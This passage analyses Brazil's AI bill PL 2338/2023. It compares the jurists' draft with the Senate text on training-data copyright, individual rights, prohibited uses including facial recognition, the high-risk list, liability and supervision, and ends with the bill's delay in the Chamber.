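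The four amendments he rejected included Amendment 161, in which Mecias de Jesus proposed letting developers use works for computational analysis if they had accessed them lawfully. Unlike the committee's exception for mining, his did not name particular kinds of institution. It would have brought the bill back towards the jurists' second paragraph.

Marcos Rogério said he agreed with the substance of the rules but objected to putting them in the AI bill. Brazil already has a special law on copyright, and he predicted that judges would have to decide which law prevailed when the two conflicted. He proposed amending the copyright law instead, through an urgent bill that could pass alongside the AI bill. The two do conflict, because the copyright law requires prior permission, while the Senate text requires payment and lets creators object. His solution would have been tidier, but creators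 would have had to give up a clause already in the Senate text for a bill that did not yet exist.

The argument about competition is harder to answer. In September 2025, a director of ITS Rio argued in slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house, that if Brazil charges for training, developers will train abroad, creators will not be paid, and Brazil will not develop competitive models of its own. The largest companies can move their training most easily, so the cost could fall mainly on the Brazilian developers that the bill is supposed to encourage.

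The June text partly addressed the problem by tying payment to whether a company offers its system commercially, which depends more on the market than on where the model was trained. Brazil could then require payment from companies that serve Brazilian customers, wherever they made their models. But this works only if the authority can find out what a foreign company trained on, which makes disclosure even more important.

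Disclosure also has practical problems. A training set may contain billions of items from the web, many without reliable ownership information, and companies may regard its composition as a trade secret. Listing every work would probably be impossible for a general-purpose model. A summary of the main sources is feasible, but a songwriter with three recordings may not find them in it. The Senate left much of this choice to regulation, so the value of the right to payment depends on rules not yet written.

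Supporters of the chapter argue that companies need it too. In September 2025, the culture ministry's copyright secretary told deputies, in slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, that leaving it out would burden companies and users. This argument makes sense if one reads current law as requiring permission for every work, because the chapter gives developers an exception for research and a way to use works whose owners have not objected. It is less convincing to a company that expects the courts to treat training as already lawful. The secretary's slides also mark several of the rights, including refusal and payment, as open to improvement.

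Another presentation to the Câmara dos Deputados that month defended the right to refuse as the basis for a licensing market, in which developers would deal with rights holders directly or through collecting societies. Brazil has such societies, but their existing mandates may not cover AI training. The audiovisual society EGEDA Brasil, for which Schirru wrote recommendations on the Senate text, has authority to collect for communication to the public and retransmission. Training would be a new kind of use, and somebody would have to work out each member's share.

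Even in a working market, the artists who campaigned for it would not necessarily get paid. The ITS director points out in slides that "rights holder" does not mean the same as "author". Record companies and publishers own many of the rights, and under art. 65 the money goes to whoever holds them. How much reaches a composer or a session musician would depend largely on contracts, many of them signed before anyone considered AI training.

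## What survived: rights, prohibitions, liability and supervision

Copyright and generative AI were mostly new subjects for the committee, but it started from the jurists' detailed chapters on rights, prohibitions, liability and supervision. Observers disagree about how much of those chapters survived.

Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* sets out the whole substitute as it stood on 3 December 2024. The text that reached the Chamber, as quoted by later commentators, matches that version on rights, prohibitions and liability, apart from small corrections. The changes Gomes announced on 5 December mainly concerned online content.

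### Rights

The jurists' text gave people the same rights whatever the system's risk category, but they could contest a decision or ask for human review only if its effects were significant.

The Senate text ties most of these rights to the system's risk category. Art. 5 gives everyone the right to know that they are interacting with an AI system, to privacy and data protection, and to protection against unlawful or abusive discrimination. Art. 6 gives the rights to explanation, contestation and human review only to people affected by high-risk systems. A company that wrongly treats its system as low-risk therefore avoids requests under Art. 6 as well as the governance duties.

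Unlike the jurists' draft, the Senate text doesn't require people who fall under art. 6 to show that the decision affected them significantly. But they may get less information, and get it later. The jurists required operators to tell people in advance who ran the system, what part humans played in the decision and which categories of personal data it used. Art. 5 of the Senate text mentions only the interaction and the fact that it is automated. The Senate text also replaces the fifteen-day deadline for an explanation with "a reasonable time", which the authority will define.

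The Senate text drops the jurists' art. 11, which left the final decision to a human in the most serious cases. The Senate's art. 8 requires human supervision of high-risk systems, with priority for irreversible effects, but waives this requirement if supervision is provably impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In that case, the company must adopt effective alternatives. The jurists had allowed an exception only for the review of a decision, and only where review was impossible.

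The Senate also changed the definition of indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral criterion puts a particular group at a disadvantage. The jurists' text treated this as discrimination unless the criterion had a reasonable and legitimate justification, whereas the Senate text does so only if the criterion is abusive or unlawful. If a hiring system marks down applicants from certain postcodes, the Senate's wording puts less pressure on the company to justify the criterion and more on the applicant to show what is wrong with it.

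In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA Rol de Direitos*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede accepts that rights should grow with risk, but wants the art. 6 rights to apply in any category once someone shows that a system has caused harm or danger. That would partly repair the effects of a wrong classification, although a person who cannot get an explanation may struggle to show the harm. The coalition also wants to keep systems off the market if supervising them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This goes further than the jurists did, and it seems too strict where the problem is only disproportionate effort, since effective alternatives may exist.

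### Prohibited uses and facial recognition

Art. 13 of the Senate text keeps some form of the jurists' three bans, which covered subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by the state. It adds bans on using personality or past behaviour to assess a person's risk of committing a crime, on systems meant to produce or spread child sexual abuse material, and on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

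Other articles weaken two of the bans on the longer list. Art. 1 excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the weapons ban would not cover the armed forces' own systems. The ban on predicting crime overlaps with art. 14, which classifies administrative authorities' use of personal profiles to predict offences as high-risk. An authority could therefore argue that its system is high-risk rather than banned.

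Several bans now depend on the system's purpose. The jurists had prohibited subliminal techniques whose aim *or effect* was harmful behaviour. The Senate text also covers techniques that are not subliminal, but only if the system's purpose is to induce such behaviour. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA Classificação de Riscos* objects that intent is hard to prove, and that a tool able to generate child abuse images would remain legal if its maker had not designed it for that. The objection is right about the ban, but Art. 13 separately requires developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems, so a developer who ignored the danger could still break the law.

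The largest change concerns remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a police database. The jurists' text allowed the police to use it continuously in public spaces only after Congress passed the specific law that art. 15 required. The police would also need a judge's authorisation and one of three grounds: a crime with a maximum sentence above two years, a search for victims or missing people, or a crime in progress.

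The Senate text bans real-time identification in public spaces but makes four exceptions:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other way to obtain the proof
- searches for victims or missing people, and serious, imminent threats to life or physical safety
- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge
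- recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants and other restrictive court orders

No further law is necessary, and only the first exception expressly requires a judge to authorise the identification beforehand. The fourth exception matters most in practice, because a camera has to scan everybody in a crowd to find people with outstanding warrants, and in a large city there are always outstanding warrants. The Senate text therefore formally bans the technology but allows the police more than the jurists did. It is stricter for private operators, since the jurists' limits applied only to public security and the new ban applies more widely.

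The coalition says that the exceptions legalise much of what Brazilian police forces already do, and that they leave the permitted uses in legal uncertainty, with no risk category. The high-risk list supports the second point, because the jurists included all biometric identification systems, while the Senate text includes only those for recognising emotions. Art. 23 fills part of the gap by requiring an algorithmic impact assessment before public bodies use biometrics to identify people, but it omits the jurists' ban on processing data about race, colour or ethnicity in such systems without express legal permission. The coalition wants no exceptions for public security, because false matches lead to wrongful arrests and affect Black Brazilians most.

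### The high-risk list

The list shrank from fourteen uses to twelve. Credit scoring disappeared, and the item on criminal investigation and public security went too, with part of it moving to the prohibitions. The committee kept the other subjects but narrowed many of them:

- Health applications count only if they assist diagnosis or medical procedures and pose a relevant risk to physical and mental integrity.
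- Education systems that select students or assess their progress count only if they are a determining factor.
- Border systems count only if they assess who may enter the country.
- Employment systems still include recruitment, promotion and dismissal, but no longer the allocation of tasks. This could matter to delivery riders and drivers whose work an app distributes.

A general exception now covers systems that do not influence the result or that perform a narrow procedural task. Courtney Lang had asked for the exception for narrow procedural tasks in September, on behalf of technology companies. Sectoral regulators may also publish lists of uses that are not high-risk within the purposes named in art. 14.

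Art. 15 still lets regulators add to the list of high-risk uses, on criteria that now include harm to children and to human health. The jurists' art. 18 had also let the authority add to the prohibited uses, but art. 15 does not.

### Liability

The jurists' art. 27 imposed strict liability (liability without fault) for high-risk and excessive-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. The Senate text removes both rules. Its art. 35 applies the Consumer Protection Code to consumer cases, and its art. 36 applies the Civil Code and special laws to the rest. When judges decide which liability regime applies, they must consider the system's autonomy, its level of risk and the nature of the parties.

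The practical effect depends on who the victim is. The Consumer Protection Code already makes suppliers liable without fault for defective products and services, so consumers keep most of their protection. A rejected job applicant, however, is usually not the recruiting company's consumer. She would have had to prove only the damage and that the system caused it under the jurists' text, but must also prove fault under the Civil Code's general rule. Art. 927 makes an exception for activities that by their nature create risks for others. She could argue that high-risk AI is one of them, but a judge would have to agree.

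Under Art. 37, the judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove her case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. The reversal covers all the requirements of liability, including causation. In that respect it is better for the victim than the jurists' rule for high-risk systems, which removed the need to prove fault but still required her to show how an opaque system had caused the damage.

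Mulholland (2026), a law professor at PUC-Rio, calls the change a setback in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*. She welcomes art. 37 but points out that it doesn't define how difficult proof must be, so victims who can afford technical experts may benefit most. She expects courts to develop inconsistent rules case by case. In one example, a professional announcer claimed that a shopping centre's advertising had used his voice through an AI tool. The lower court dismissed the claim because the voice was AI-generated. In October 2024 the São Paulo appeal court annulled that ruling and ordered an expert comparison of the voices.

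Mulholland also argues that the jurists' regime encouraged companies to assess risks and document decisions so they could avoid or reduce liability. This is convincing for presumed fault, because a company can use good records to rebut the presumption. It is less convincing for strict liability, because a careful company still has to pay for damage it causes, although this gives it a reason to prevent damage.

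The consumer organisation Idec (2024) had asked for strict and joint liability for every AI system, which was more than the jurists offered. Joint liability would let a victim claim the full amount from any company involved, whereas the jurists made each company responsible only for its share.

### Supervision and sanctions

The jurists left the choice of a central authority to the executive branch. The Senate text names the ANPD and requires the coordinating authority to have technical and decision-making autonomy, a safeguard missing from the jurists' text. The Senate also created the SIA, which is coordinated by the ANPD and includes the sectoral regulators, a council for regulatory cooperation and a committee of experts and scientists.

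Art. 4 rules out any hierarchy between the coordinating authority and the sectoral regulators, although Brasil de Fato described the system as under the ANPD's supervision. According to Palma (2025), in *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA*, the authority coordinates the system, issues general rules and regulates whatever no sectoral body covers. Sectoral regulators write the specific rules for their fields, receive impact assessments and incident reports, and impose penalties. The Central Bank would probably handle a bank's AI system, while a recruitment tool would fall to the ANPD if no other regulator had authority over it.

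The jurists had also expected sectoral regulators to keep their powers, so relying on them more extends a principle already in the jurists' design. It lets people who know the industry make the decisions, but similar systems may face different standards, and a regulator close to its industry may be lenient. The ANPD can order audits of high-risk systems, which gives it some ability to detect these problems.

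Under art. 23 of the Senate text, public bodies no longer have to hold a consultation and a hearing before using a high-risk system.

The sanctions hardly changed. The R$50 million and 2% limits remain, as do suspension and the mandatory fine for excessive-risk systems. Gomes rejected Amendment 173, which would have restricted combining penalties for the same conduct.

### A refused loan under both texts

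Art. 17 of the jurists' text, in the version published by Senado Federal, lists credit scoring as high-risk. If a bank's credit-scoring system refuses someone a loan, the applicant can ask which data and criteria the system used, correct mistakes, contest the refusal and request human review. The bank must have an impact assessment, including tests for discrimination, and publish its conclusions.

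Idec found in May 2024 that credit scoring was missing from the committee's preliminary text. It is also missing from the approved text, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede was still asking for its return in August 2025. A credit applicant could argue that credit is an "essential" private service, which art. 14 covers. But the jurists' draft had the same item on essential services and listed credit separately, so the removal of the credit item counts against that reading. A regulator could also add credit scoring later.

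Unless one of these routes succeeds, the AI law gives the applicant only the general rights in art. 5. Art. 20 of Brazil's data protection law also lets her request a review of fully automated decisions, expressly including those about her credit profile, and obtain information about the criteria used. The article doesn't require a human reviewer, and it doesn't apply if a bank employee made the final decision with the system's help.

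If the refusal causes damage for which the law allows compensation, liability changes little, because the applicant is normally the bank's consumer. The missing impact assessment matters more. Mulholland gives the example of a system that repeatedly refuses loans to people of a particular ethnic origin. Each of them sees only one refusal, so only testing the system as a whole reveals the pattern.

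### How the two texts compare

| Element | Jurists' text | Senate text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the system | Arts. 5 and 7: detailed and in advance | Art. 5: interaction and automated character | Narrowed |
| Explanation, contestation, human review | Arts. 8–10: any risk category | Art. 6: high risk only | Narrowed |
| Final human decision in grave cases | Art. 11 | Art. 8: supervision, with exceptions | Replaced |
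| Protection from discrimination | Art. 12 | Art. 5, with a narrower definition | Narrowed |
| State social scoring | Art. 14: banned | Art. 13: banned | Kept |
| Autonomous weapons, child abuse material | No specific ban | Art. 13: banned | Added |
| Individual crime prediction | Art. 17: high risk | Art. 13: banned, with an overlap in art. 14 | Added as a ban |
| Live biometric identification | Art. 15: needs a federal law and a judge | Art. 13: banned, with four exceptions | Replaced |
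| High-risk list | Art. 17: fourteen uses | Art. 14: twelve, without credit scoring | Narrowed |
| Liability | Arts. 27–29: depends on risk category | Arts. 35–39: existing codes | Replaced |
| Supervision | Arts. 32–35: central authority | Arts. 45–54: SIA, coordinated by the ANPD | Replaced |
| Fines and suspension | Art. 36 | Art. 50 | Kept |

### The competing verdicts

Gomes maintained that he had kept a core of guarantees. The Senate text does keep the bill's structure, which combines individual rights with prohibitions, duties for high-risk systems and penalties. But it keeps much less of the jurists' design for ordinary systems. Art. 17 reduces their basic governance measures to one general duty to keep systems safe and respect people's rights, and leaves the details to regulation.

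Before the vote, an article in Brasil de Fato warned that advanced rights and duties would achieve little if they applied only to a limited set of high-risk systems. The comparison largely supports this for the rights to explanation, contestation and review, which now depend on a shorter list of such systems. The article also warned that regulators would lose the power to add systems to the list, but they kept it.

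Business groups could still find the bill burdensome, because the main duties for high-risk systems remained. Gomes also rejected Amendment 169, which would have made the rights in art. 6 subject to further tests such as reasonableness, technical feasibility and usefulness. But FIEMG's *Estudo PL 2338/2023* (2025), written for companies by the industry federation of Minas Gerais, acknowledges that the approved text incorporates improvements suggested in the Senate. A company whose system is not high-risk has much less to do than under the jurists' text, unless it also trains or offers generative AI.

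The commission of jurists finished its work in 2022 and issued no joint verdict on the Senate's changes. One of its members, Bruno Bioni, is a founder of Data Privacy Brasil, which supported the November text. The organisation's support for passing the bill doesn't mean that Bioni approved of every change, especially on liability, where the Senate abandoned the jurists' model.

### The bill in the Chamber

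The Chamber formed a special committee on AI in 2025 and held hearings, which both sides used to reopen points settled in the Senate. In December the government sent Congress a separate bill on the SIA. Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, notes that this bill alters the provisions in the AI bill. The new bill also puts "development" before regulation and governance in the system's name. The government probably sent it for constitutional reasons, because only the president may propose laws that create or restructure federal executive bodies, and the SIA originated in the Senate.

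In June 2026 the Chamber's president deferred the vote on PL 2338 until there was an agreement with the Senate. According to a July report, the vote would take place after the October elections.
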